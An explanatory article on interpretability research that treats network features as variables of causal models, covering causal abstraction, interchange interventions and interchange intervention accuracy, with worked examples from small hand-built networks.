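# Network features as high-level causal variables found by interchange interventions

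## Features, causal models and interventions

In research on neural networks, a feature is a part of a network's internal state that stands for something, such as whether a sentence contains a negation or whether two inputs are equal. There are several accounts of what makes a part of the state a feature. In one, drawn from the theory of causality, a feature is a part that plays the role of a variable in a simple algorithm that describes what the network computes. To test whether a part plays this role, researchers change it while the network is running and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

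Anyone who has a network's parameters can calculate every number inside it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that in this sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, but that these facts don't help them understand the principles behind its behaviour. An algorithm stated in human concepts would be easier to understand, but it is only worth having if it is faithful to what happens inside the network.

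### Activations, directions and subspaces

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights. The numbers that the units compute for a particular input are the network's activations, which differ from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

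Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network maintains a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its components' outputs to it. The online notes *mechanistic interpretability part 4* (2025) compare the residual stream to a shared communication bus.

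A list of activations is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, which makes it possible to talk about directions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. Their network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to answer "true" only when both are true. It has two hidden units with these activations:

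h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The network then adds h₁ and h₂, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. The output is correct in all four cases.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ | −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | 1 | 0 |
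| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |

Both inputs affect both hidden units, so neither unit alone represents x₁ or x₂. But the weighted sum in the fifth column equals x₁ in every row, and the one in the last column equals x₂. Each sum is the projection of the point (h₁, h₂) onto a direction in the plane. The x₁ direction is 20 degrees from the h₁ axis, and the x₂ direction is perpendicular to the x₁ direction. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees would therefore give coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂.

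A subspace is a set of such directions, and its value for a given input is the projection of the activations onto those directions. Each subspace in the example has one direction, but in a network with thousands of activations per layer, a variable with many possible values may need several.

### Why a single neuron is often the wrong unit

In the two-unit network, each neuron helps represent two concepts, and each concept is spread across two neurons. Large networks show the same pattern. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons in the first layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic, and polysemantic neurons become more common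 in later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as m features in d dimensions, with m much larger than d. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other to some extent. A network can tolerate this when the features are sparse, meaning only a few are active on any one input, because most of the possible interference then never occurs. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates the effect in small artificial networks, but makes more cautious claims about how many of its detailed findings carry over to real ones.

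Spreading a concept over many units also helps a network generalize, as *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) explains. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections that lead out of the units active for chimpanzees. If the pattern for gorillas shares many of those units, the same adjustment changes what the network predicts about gorillas. A scheme with one unit per animal needs some extra process to generalize this way.

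There is a further reason not to start from individual coordinates in the residual stream. The mathematical theory of transformers suggests that these coordinates are arbitrary and no more likely to carry information than random directions. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates do stand out in real transformers, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a training procedure that normalizes its updates separately for each dimension. If that is right, these coordinates stand out as a by-product of training, which gives little reason to expect them to match human concepts.

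### Information that is present and information that the network uses

If a concept may lie along any direction, researchers need a way to look for it. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a concept's value from a network's activations. If a probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note that a representation may carry information by coincidence, and that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the network had already learned.

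Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove the point with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Of its three hidden units, the first computes x + y, the second computes x + y + z, and the third copies z. The output is a weighted sum of these units, with weights 0, 1 and 0. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units have the values 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

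A probe on the first unit recovers x + y exactly on every input, but the unit has no effect on the output because its output weight is zero. Changing its value from 3 to 9, for example, would leave the output at 6.

Probes on trained language models leave the same uncertainty. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in a single word, such as "flowers" in place of "plants", and the right answer depends on which word is more general. The researchers trained probes for this relation at 36 places in the network and got high accuracy at 34 of them. The probes did badly when the labels were random, so they were not simply memorizing. But high accuracy at almost every place is little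 evidence of where the network gets the relation from when it produces an answer.

### Causal models and interventions

To find out what a network uses, one has to change something and look at the effect. The theory of causality makes this precise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. To run the model, one starts with the inputs, which are the variables that depend on no others, and computes the other variables from them in order.

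Take the most obvious algorithm for adding x, y and z. It computes three variables:

- S₁ = x + y
- w = z
- S₂ = S₁ + w

On the input (1, 2, 3), S₁ is 3, w is 3, and the output S₂ is 6.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and suspends the rule that normally determines it. Variables that depend on it are recomputed from the new value, and everything else stays the same. If someone sets S₁ to 9 while the input remains (1, 2, 3), w is still 3 and S₂ becomes 12. Someone who only observed that S₁ was 9 would conclude that x and y were not 1 and 2, whereas the intervention leaves x and y unchanged and breaks their link to S₁. Setting S₂ to 12 would change neither S₁ nor w, because neither depends on S₂.

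A neural network is itself a causal model. Its activations are the variables, and its weights and functions supply the rules. In the two-unit network above, the input (0, 1) gives h₁ = −0.34 and the answer "false". Setting h₁ to 1.34 raises the final sum from −1.20 to 0.48 and changes the answer to "true". Such experiments are much easier on networks than on people, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same input under as many interventions as they like. Vig and colleagues point out that a doctor cannot give a patient a drug and also observe what would have happened without it.

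We can run the same test on the three-number network as on the algorithm. The network's first hidden unit always equals x + y, as S₁ does, but it is not S₁ because it doesn't have the same effect on the output. Setting S₁ to 9 changes the algorithm's output from 6 to 12, while setting the unit to 9 leaves the network's output at 6.

Now suppose the output weights were 1, 0 and 1 instead of 0, 1 and 0. The altered network would give the same answer as the original on every input, and its hidden activations would be identical, so every probe would score the same. But setting the first unit to 9 produces 12 in the altered network and not in the original, so we can distinguish the two networks only by intervening.

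### Features as variables of an algorithm

More generally, the proposal defines a feature as any part of the activations that behaves, under intervention, like a variable in a simple algorithm. The part can be a neuron, a group of neurons, a direction or a larger subspace. To qualify, it must depend on the inputs as the variable does, and changing it must affect the output as changing the variable would.

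On this account, a feature is always relative to an algorithm, so researchers cannot tell that a direction is a feature by inspecting activations alone. They first need a hypothesis about what the network computes. In the method of Geiger, Lu and colleagues, the researcher writes down a causal model that might explain the network's behaviour, searches for parts of the network that could correspond to the model's variables, and then tests the correspondence by intervening.

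In this literature, an alignment is a match between the variables of an algorithm and parts of a network's activations. This use of the word is unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human aims.

In the adding network, the number 9 stands for nine, but in a trained language model nobody knows beforehand which activations would stand for a value such as "the first word is more general". Researchers get around this with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on a second input for which the variable has the value they want and copy the activations from that run into the original run.

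### Where the idea came from

The account joins two lines of work that began separately. The older is research on distributed representations in the 1980s. In a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), Paul Smolensky examined how the neural and conceptual descriptions of a network relate. He proposed that a network's state may become interpretable when described in coordinates that do not line up with individual neurons, as happens in the two-unit example when the axes turn by 20 degrees.

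The other line comes from the study of causality and at first had little to do with neural networks. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when a detailed causal model and a coarse one describe the same system. A litre of gas contains roughly 10²² molecules, yet people reason about it successfully in terms of temperature and pressure. Total cholesterol is a coarse variable that works less well. Doctors once took it to be a cause of heart disease, but experiments that used diet to raise or lower it gave contradictory results. It is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, one of which raises the risk while the other lowers it. Changing the total therefore has no single effect, since two diets can change it by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Rubenstein and colleagues required the two models to be consistent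 about the effects of interventions, and later work developed this requirement into the theory of causal abstraction.

In 2020 two groups brought interventions of this kind to language networks. After probing BERT, Geiger, Richardson and Potts copied activations between inputs and found several subsets of their data on which the network responded as a short algorithm predicted. They acknowledged that the method lacked a formal grounding, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues supplied in a 2021 paper using causal abstraction. Vig and colleagues started from mediation analysis, which medical researchers use to separate a drug's direct effect from its indirect effects, such as those of the aspirin patients take for headaches the drug causes. They treated neurons and attention heads (the transformer components that move information between token positions) as the intermediate step. After "The nurse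 said that", the language model GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of about 22 percent and "he" about 3 percent. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised "he" to about 32 percent and lowered "she" to about 2 percent. To measure how much of this shift passed through one component, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave that component the value it would have had with "man". Most of the effect passed through a small part of the network.

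Both groups worked with whole vectors, individual neurons or attention heads. The theory was similarly limited because it could not yet handle high-level variables that draw on overlapping sets of low-level ones, as they normally do in a network with distributed representations. In 2023, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied Smolensky's idea by intervening on directions instead of neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory to cover such interventions.

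## What it means for an algorithm to describe a network's computation

An algorithm with a few variables and a network with thousands of activations have no variables in common, so comparing them requires a mapping. The mapping pairs network states with values of the algorithm's variables, and changes to the network with interventions on the algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when the algorithm correctly describes the network under such a mapping.

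### Exact transformation

One of the most general definitions is exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues write it as a single equation:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

- L is the low-level model (the network) and H is the high-level model (the algorithm).
- i is an intervention on the network, and Lᵢ is the network with that intervention in force.
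- Run(Lᵢ) is the complete list of values that the variables take when the altered network runs.
- τ (tau) is a map that turns a complete list of low-level values into a complete list of high-level values.
- ω (omega) is a map that turns a low-level intervention into a high-level one, so H_ω(i) is the algorithm under the matching intervention.

On the left side of the equation, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. On the right side, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm with it. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if the two results match for every intervention that ω covers. Giving the network an input counts as an intervention on its input variables, so the equation covers ordinary runs too.

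Both maps may leave some low-level states and interventions without a translation, but every high-level state and intervention needs at least one low-level counterpart. Otherwise the algorithm could contain a variable that corresponds to nothing in the network. The map ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention sets everything another sets and more, the same must be true of their translations.

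Some exact transformations, called constructive abstractions, discard detail. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give the example of assembly code implemented by computer hardware that operates on bits of memory. The code describes the process precisely but leaves out much of what the hardware does. Other exact transformations, called translations, keep every detail and only change the variables.

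### Constructive abstraction

In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and a rule for computing its value from theirs. The groups do not overlap, and low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm go into a leftover group. The groups and rules determine τ and ω, and the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if these maps satisfy the equation.

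The standard example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both mismatch, and "no" otherwise. The psychologist David Premack described a task of this kind in 1983, and researchers use it to test abstract reasoning. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but other primates and pigeons have not.

With 0s and 1s as the objects, a circuit of three gates solves the task. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they are different:

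- B₁ compares A₁ with A₂
- B₂ compares A₃ with A₄
- C compares B₁ with B₂

Geiger and colleagues also build a network by hand for the same task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

v₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄), v₂ = ReLU(u₃ + u₄ − u₁ − u₂), v₃ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂), v₄ = ReLU(u₃ + u₄)

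y = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 0.99v₃ − 0.99v₄)

At most one of u₁ and u₂ is above zero on any input, so their sum is the absolute difference between x₁ and x₂. The sum of u₃ and u₄ is the absolute difference for the second pair.

The circuit's inputs A₁ to A₄ correspond to x₁ to x₄. B₁ corresponds to the group {u₁, u₂} and is 1 if the two units are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ corresponds to {u₃, u₄} by the same rule. C corresponds to y and is 1 if y is zero and 0 if y is positive. The units v₁ to v₄ don't correspond to any variable in the circuit.

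| Input | Intervention | u₁ to u₄ | v₁ to v₄ | y | B₁, B₂, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | none | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | none | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The last column gives the values obtained by applying the rules to the network, and the circuit computes the same values in each row. In the bottom row, the input is (1, 1, 0, 1), for which the circuit normally has B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. Setting B₁ to 0 makes the two intermediate values equal and changes C to 1. The matching change in the network sets u₁ to 1 and u₂ to 0, which lowers y from 0.01 to 0. Setting u₁ to 0 and u₂ to 1 would have the same effect, and ω maps both changes to "set B₁ to 0".

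All the cases can be checked together because the second layer depends on the first only through two sums, s = u₁ + u₂ and t = u₃ + u₄. Each sum is 0 when its pair matches and 1 when it doesn't, whether the values come from the input or from an intervention. The output is ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99(s + t)), which is 0 when s and t are equal and 0.01 when they are not, so the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network.

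The two 0.99 terms must be subtracted. If they were added, the input (1, 0, 0, 1) would give an output of 1.98, and so the wrong answer. On 0s and 1s the network would work without these terms, because |s − t| alone is enough, but they are needed when objects have other codes. If the members of one pair differ by 0.3 and those of the other by 0.8, both pairs mismatch, but |s − t| is 0.5. Subtracting 0.99 times the sum of the differences, 1.1, brings the total below zero and gives the right answer. The larger version of the example in *Causal Abstraction* codes each shape as two arbitrary numbers. In a companion notebook, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger programs a version with weights of −0.999999 and tests it with 2,048 interventions on the units for one pair or both. The network's answers matched the algorithm's in every case.

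The rule for B₁ must be restricted to states that some input produces. No input made of 0s and 1s sets both u₁ and u₂ to 0.5. If someone set them to those values, the rule would give "same" because the units are equal, but the network would add them, get 1 and continue as if the pair were different. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues restrict the rules for all hidden units in this way, so this intervention has no translation and cannot count against the circuit.

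They also prove that three steps are enough to carry out such a matching: drop some variables, merge others into groups, and merge values that make no difference. Here the first step drops v₁ to v₄. The second treats u₁ and u₂ as one variable with the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the third merges (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different". Merging values can improve an explanation, as the philosopher Stephen Yablo illustrates with a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, citing crimson as the cause is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

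### Translation

Constructive abstraction requires a separate group of neurons for each variable in the algorithm, and many networks lack such groups. In the two-unit network that outputs "true" when both of its inputs are true, each neuron depends on both inputs. If an algorithm has one variable for x₁ and another for x₂, those variables therefore cannot be matched to separate neurons.

A translation gets around this by describing the same state in new coordinates. The map must be invertible, so that one can always recover the original activations. In the two-unit network, the rotation by 20 degrees turns the activations h₁ and h₂ into coordinates r₁ and r₂, which equal x₁ and x₂. The network outputs "true" when 1.28r₁ + 0.60r₂ is above 1.8. Geiger and colleagues prove that a translation is always an exact transformation, so evidence for an algorithm comes from whether its variables match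 separate groups of the new coordinates, not from the translation itself.

To intervene on a new coordinate, a researcher converts the network's state to the new coordinates, changes the chosen one and converts back. For example, the input (0, 1) gives r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, and the network outputs "false". Setting r₁ to 1 and rotating back changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and h₂ from 0.94 to 1.28. The network then outputs "true", matching the algorithm's output when its first variable is set to 1.

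This operation gives each neuron a new rule, whereas an ordinary intervention sets neurons to constants. With r₁ held at 1, the first neuron is 0.94 − 0.34x₂ and the second is 0.34 + 0.94x₂, so both still depend on x₂. *Causal Abstraction* calls an operation "interventional" if it replaces rules in a way that may depend on the old ones.

Without further limits, an interventional could do anything to a network. Geiger and colleagues therefore define an intervention algebra as a set of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions in two respects. Operations on different variables must have the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable must override the first. An operation that flips a 0/1 variable fails the second condition, because flipping twice restores the original value. Operations that set one digit of a number meet both conditions, so it is legitimate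 to treat a variable holding 472 as three one-digit variables. Every translation provides an intervention algebra.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) restate the theory using category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. They point out that earlier work used interventions of this kind without deriving their form. Their derivation leads to the same procedure of translating, intervening and translating back, so it gives the procedure a firmer theoretical basis without changing how researchers run experiments.

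### Abstraction under translation

The definition that researchers apply to trained networks combines the two operations. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that network. One first chooses new coordinates and then groups them. The circuit for pairs meets this definition for the hand-built network with a translation that changes nothing, while the algorithm for the two-unit network needs the rotation as its translation.

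Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction under translation of the system. They see this as a precise version of an idea from the philosopher David Chalmers and others that a system implements a computation by mirroring the computation's causal structure.

At first they present it only as a necessary condition, since some philosophers think that implementing a computation also requires the system's states to represent the right things. By the end of the paper they are inclined to accept it as a full, though minimal, account of implementation, because it guarantees control. For any question about an intervention on the algorithm, some operation on the network gives the matching answer. They add that an algorithm can meet this standard without explaining much, especially about untested inputs.

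### A circuit that qualifies only after an odd change of variables

The same paper contains a second circuit that shows how much depends on the choice of translation. It solves the same task, but takes a shortcut:

- D₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same
- D₂ is 1 if both pairs match or both mismatch, and it depends directly on all four inputs
- C copies D₂

The shortcut circuit is correct on all 16 inputs, but it works differently from the three-gate circuit. D₁ always has the same value as B₁ but has no effect on the answer. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), setting B₁ to 0 changes the three-gate circuit's answer from 0 to 1, but setting D₁ to 0 leaves the shortcut circuit's answer at 0. The shortcut circuit also has no variable for whether the second pair matches. The three-gate circuit is therefore not a constructive abstraction of the shortcut circuit.

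A change of variables gives the shortcut circuit exactly the same rules as the three-gate circuit. It keeps the inputs and C as they are, sets B₁ equal to D₁, and sets B₂ to 1 if D₁ and D₂ are the same and 0 if they are different. The map is invertible because comparing B₁ with B₂ gives back D₂. B₂ also correctly indicates whether the second pair matches. For instance, if D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, the first pair matches and the two pairs disagree, so the second pair must mismatch, and B₂ is 0.

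The shortcut circuit therefore implements the three-gate algorithm under this definition, but the interventions become more complicated. "Set B₁ to 0" now means fixing D₁ at 0 and giving D₂ a new rule, under which it is 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), this makes D₂ equal to 1, and C changes to 1 as predicted. "Set B₁ to 1" requires the opposite rule for D₂, under which it is 1 when A₃ and A₄ are the same.

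These operations produce the right answers by rewriting the variable that already holds the answer. The rotation of the two-unit network also rewrites rules, so rewriting alone is not suspicious. But the rotation only takes weighted sums of the neurons, and the network still performs the algorithm's logical step of checking that both inputs are true. In the shortcut circuit, the translation itself contains a same-or-different comparison, which is the operation the circuit is supposed to perform. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people will feel strongly that the shortcut circuit does not implement the algorithm. They attribute this to intuitions about good explanation and keep the definition.

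A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which class of maps the researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the claim can become trivial if every invertible map is allowed. A researcher who allows only rotations would reject the translation of the shortcut circuit, because comparing two values is not a rotation. Researchers usually justify such a limit by arguing that later parts of a system can easily read information that lies along a direction. Much research on language models assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts lie along directions.

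In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues worry that building this assumption into the theory would rule out real structure. They cite the "onion representations" that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. In these, a vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. No rotation separates symbol from position. Geiger and colleagues would rather treat the usefulness of a given set of coordinates as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

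Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter kind of abstraction, in which each rule of the algorithm must correspond to a particular arrangement of parts in the low-level model. If translations remained unrestricted, the shortcut circuit would pass this test too, because after its change of variables it is identical to the three-gate circuit, rule for rule.

### What makes something a feature, and what it represents

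A feature is therefore the group of coordinates, under a given map, that corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables, so it depends on both the map and the algorithm. Its value on each input is the value of that variable. In the hand-built network, u₁ and u₂ together are the feature for whether the first pair matches. Neither unit is enough alone. For example, u₁ is zero both when the inputs are equal and when x₂ is larger. Whether the shortcut circuit has a feature for the second pair depends on whether comparisons are allowed in the map.

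People usually want to go further and say that a feature represents a property, such as two faces having the same expression. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for this from earlier work by their co-author Jacqueline Harding. The feature must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the feature to misrepresent the property.

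Suppose A₃ and A₄ stand for two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. B₂ carries information about whether the expressions match, since it is 1 exactly when they do. The circuit uses this information, because C depends on B₂. If both faces smile and someone sets B₂ to 0, B₂ misrepresents them and the circuit gives the wrong answer. The idle unit in the three-number network also carries information, but the network doesn't use it because the unit's output weight is zero.

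The third condition is harder to apply to networks that make mistakes on their own. Suppose we remove the connection from x₄ to u₄ in the hand-built network. When the second pair is (0, 1), u₃ and u₄ are now both zero, which normally means "same". The network gives the wrong answer on the 4 of 16 inputs that have this second pair. A natural explanation is that u₃ and u₄ misrepresent the pair as matching.

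However, a different circuit describes the damaged network perfectly. Its B₂ gate outputs 0 for the pair (1, 0) and 1 for every other pair. Under this circuit, u₃ and u₄ correctly represent an odd property, and nothing is misrepresented. By the definition, this circuit is the better description, because the equation holds for it without exception. Geiger and colleagues conclude that talk of misrepresentation may depend on preferring a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one. They suggest that this preference could be justified if a larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and corrects them over time, or if the simpler algorithm leads to better predictions.

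Anyone who prefers the simpler algorithm needs to measure how closely it fits. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a graded version of exact transformation in *Causal Abstraction*. The researcher chooses how to measure the gap between the two sides of the equation, what probability to assign each intervention, and how to combine the gaps into a single number. For the damaged network, one could check only whether the final answers agree, weight the 16 inputs equally, and make no further interventions. The three-gate circuit would then score 12 out of 16.

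## Swapping activations and scoring the result

The damaged network's score of 12 out of 16 involved no interventions. To score a match under interventions as well, researchers need many changes to the network for which they already know the matching changes to the algorithm. They get these from pairs of inputs, because each pair defines both changes.

### One swap, step by step

One algorithm for adding three numbers computes S₁ = x + y and w = z, then sums S₁ and w. The hypothesis is that the network's first hidden unit plays the role of S₁. A Stanford AI Lab tutorial illustrates the test with the inputs (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6). The first is the base input, whose run the researcher alters, and the second is the source input, which provides the new value.

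1. Run the network on the source input and store the value of the first hidden unit, which is 9.
2. Run the network on the base input, but replace that unit's value, 4, with the stored 9. Compute everything after it as usual.
3. Read the network's output.
4. Make the matching swap in the algorithm. S₁ is 9 from the source, w is 5 from the base, and the output is 14.
5. Check whether the two outputs are the same.

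The version of the adding network with output weights 1, 0 and 1 outputs 14, as predicted. The version with weights 0, 1 and 0 still outputs 9, so it fails.

Many papers call this operation activation patching. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that the term also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. A copied value, by contrast, is always one the network computes for some input.

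### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N_P←s(b) = H_X←s(b)]

- The sum runs over n pairs of a base input b and a source input s.
- N_P←s(b) is the network's output on b when the part P has the value it takes on s.
- H_X←s(b) is the algorithm's output on b when the variable X has the value it takes on s.
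- 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

The two-unit network is small enough to score completely. The algorithm has a variable V₁ that copies x₁, a variable V₂ that copies x₂, and an output that is true when V₁ and V₂ are both true. Suppose someone proposes that the neuron h₁ is V₁.

With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm takes V₁ = 1 from the source, keeps V₂ = 1 from the base and outputs "true". In the network, h₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The final sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". The table gives the final sum for every pair. The network outputs "true" when the sum is positive.

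| Base | Source 0, 0 | Source 1, 0 | Source 0, 1 | Source 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.80 | −0.86 | −2.14 | −1.20 |
| 1, 0 | −1.46 | −0.52 | −1.80 | −0.86 |
| 0, 1 | −0.86 | 0.08 | −1.20 | −0.26 |
| 1, 1 | −0.52 | 0.42 | −0.86 | 0.08 |

The algorithm outputs "true" in the four cells where the base has x₂ = 1 and the source has x₁ = 1. The network's output matches the algorithm's in three of these cells and in all twelve others, so IIA is 15/16, or about 94 percent.

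If the source is (s₁, s₂) and the base is (b₁, b₂), the final sum after the swap is 0.94s₁ − 0.34s₂ + 0.34b₁ + 0.94b₂ − 1.8. The algorithm's answer depends only on s₁ and b₂. The s₂ and b₁ terms are usually too small to change the network's answer, but they change it for the one pair that fails.

The network answers all four ordinary inputs correctly, so perfect behaviour does not guarantee perfect IIA. Geiger and colleagues, who built this example in 2023, treat the single failure as a counterexample to the proposed match. Swapping along the rotated x₁ direction instead of h₁ gives 16 out of 16.

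### Baselines

A score of 94 percent is less impressive next to the scores that trivial swaps would get. The next table compares several of these swaps, and separates the pairs for which the algorithm's answer should change from those for which it should stay the same.

| Swap | All 16 pairs | 4 pairs that should change | 12 pairs that should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, tested as V₁ | 15 | 3 | 12 |
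| h₂, tested as V₂ | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Nothing copied, tested as V₁ | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Output always "false", tested as V₁ | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Both neurons copied, tested as V₁ | 12 | 3 | 9 |

All three trivial swaps score 75 percent, so the single neurons are 19 points better than doing nothing. If the researcher weighted the pairs so that half the expected answers were "true" and half were "false", h₁ would score 87.5 percent and a swap that always gave "false" would score 50 percent. Geiger and colleagues balanced their datasets this way for the task with two pairs of objects, so chance on that task is 50 percent.

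Copying both neurons is an example of whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation vector and so makes the network answer as it would on the source input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that when the expected answer is the correct answer for the source input, the IIA of whole-state patching equals the network's ordinary accuracy on the source inputs. A high IIA is then easy to get and is little evidence that a smaller part of the state holds the variable.

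### Which pairs go into the score

Scoring only the pairs whose answer should change gives a swap that does nothing a score of zero, but it can also hide failures. Geiger and colleagues (2021) called such pairs "impactful" and used only these to calculate success rates at individual locations in BERT. In the two-unit network, this choice would give h₂ a perfect score because it would exclude h₂'s one failure. That failure has base (1, 1) and source (0, 1), where x₂ is 1 in both inputs, so the answer should stay "true". The choice would also give h₁ and whole-state patching the same score, three out of four.

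A test therefore needs both kinds of pair. For example, when Mueller and colleagues try to change a model's information about a city's continent, half of the base prompts ask about the continent and half ask about something else. The swap should change the answers to the first half but not to the second.

The pairs must also distinguish the variable from others that would produce the same answer. In a multiple-choice question, a model might store the position of the right option or the letter printed beside it. Suppose the base question's options are labeled A to D and the right answer is B, while the source question's right answer is in fourth place. If the source also uses A to D, swapping either the position or the letter should give D. If it uses W to Z, swapping the position should still give D, but swapping the letter should give Z. Mueller and colleagues include pairs of the second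 kind. In the language model Gemma-2 2B, whole-state patching at the best layer scored 100 percent for the letter and 77 percent for the position.

Another choice is how to treat inputs that the network gets wrong. If the algorithm always gives the right answer, a wrong answer from the network can lower IIA even when the swap changes nothing. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, includes a control that copies an input's own activations back into its run. The model's answer stayed the same in all 128 trials, but only 112 of the answers were correct, so scoring against the right answers would give 87.5 percent.

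Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping every pair in which the model gets either input wrong, so the score covers only inputs the model answers correctly. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of school science questions, this excludes at least the 21 percent of questions it answers incorrectly. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) takes the expected answers from the model itself instead of an answer key, which allows it to keep the inputs the model gets wrong. This suits researchers who want to explain the model's errors as well as its correct answers.

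Papers also differ in how many variables they swap at once. The 2023 definition by Geiger and colleagues allows a separate source input for each variable, and in their experiments with two variables they randomly swapped either one or both. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) counts a pair as a success only if the swap works for every variable in the algorithm. By that rule the two-unit network scores 14/16 instead of 15/16, because h₁ and h₂ fail on different pairs. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same pairs and rule.

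### What a perfect score establishes

If an algorithm has a single intermediate variable and its outputs match the network's after a swap for every possible pair of inputs, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. This holds because every value of the variable comes from some input, so the swaps cover every intervention on it. Geiger and colleagues gave this argument in 2021.

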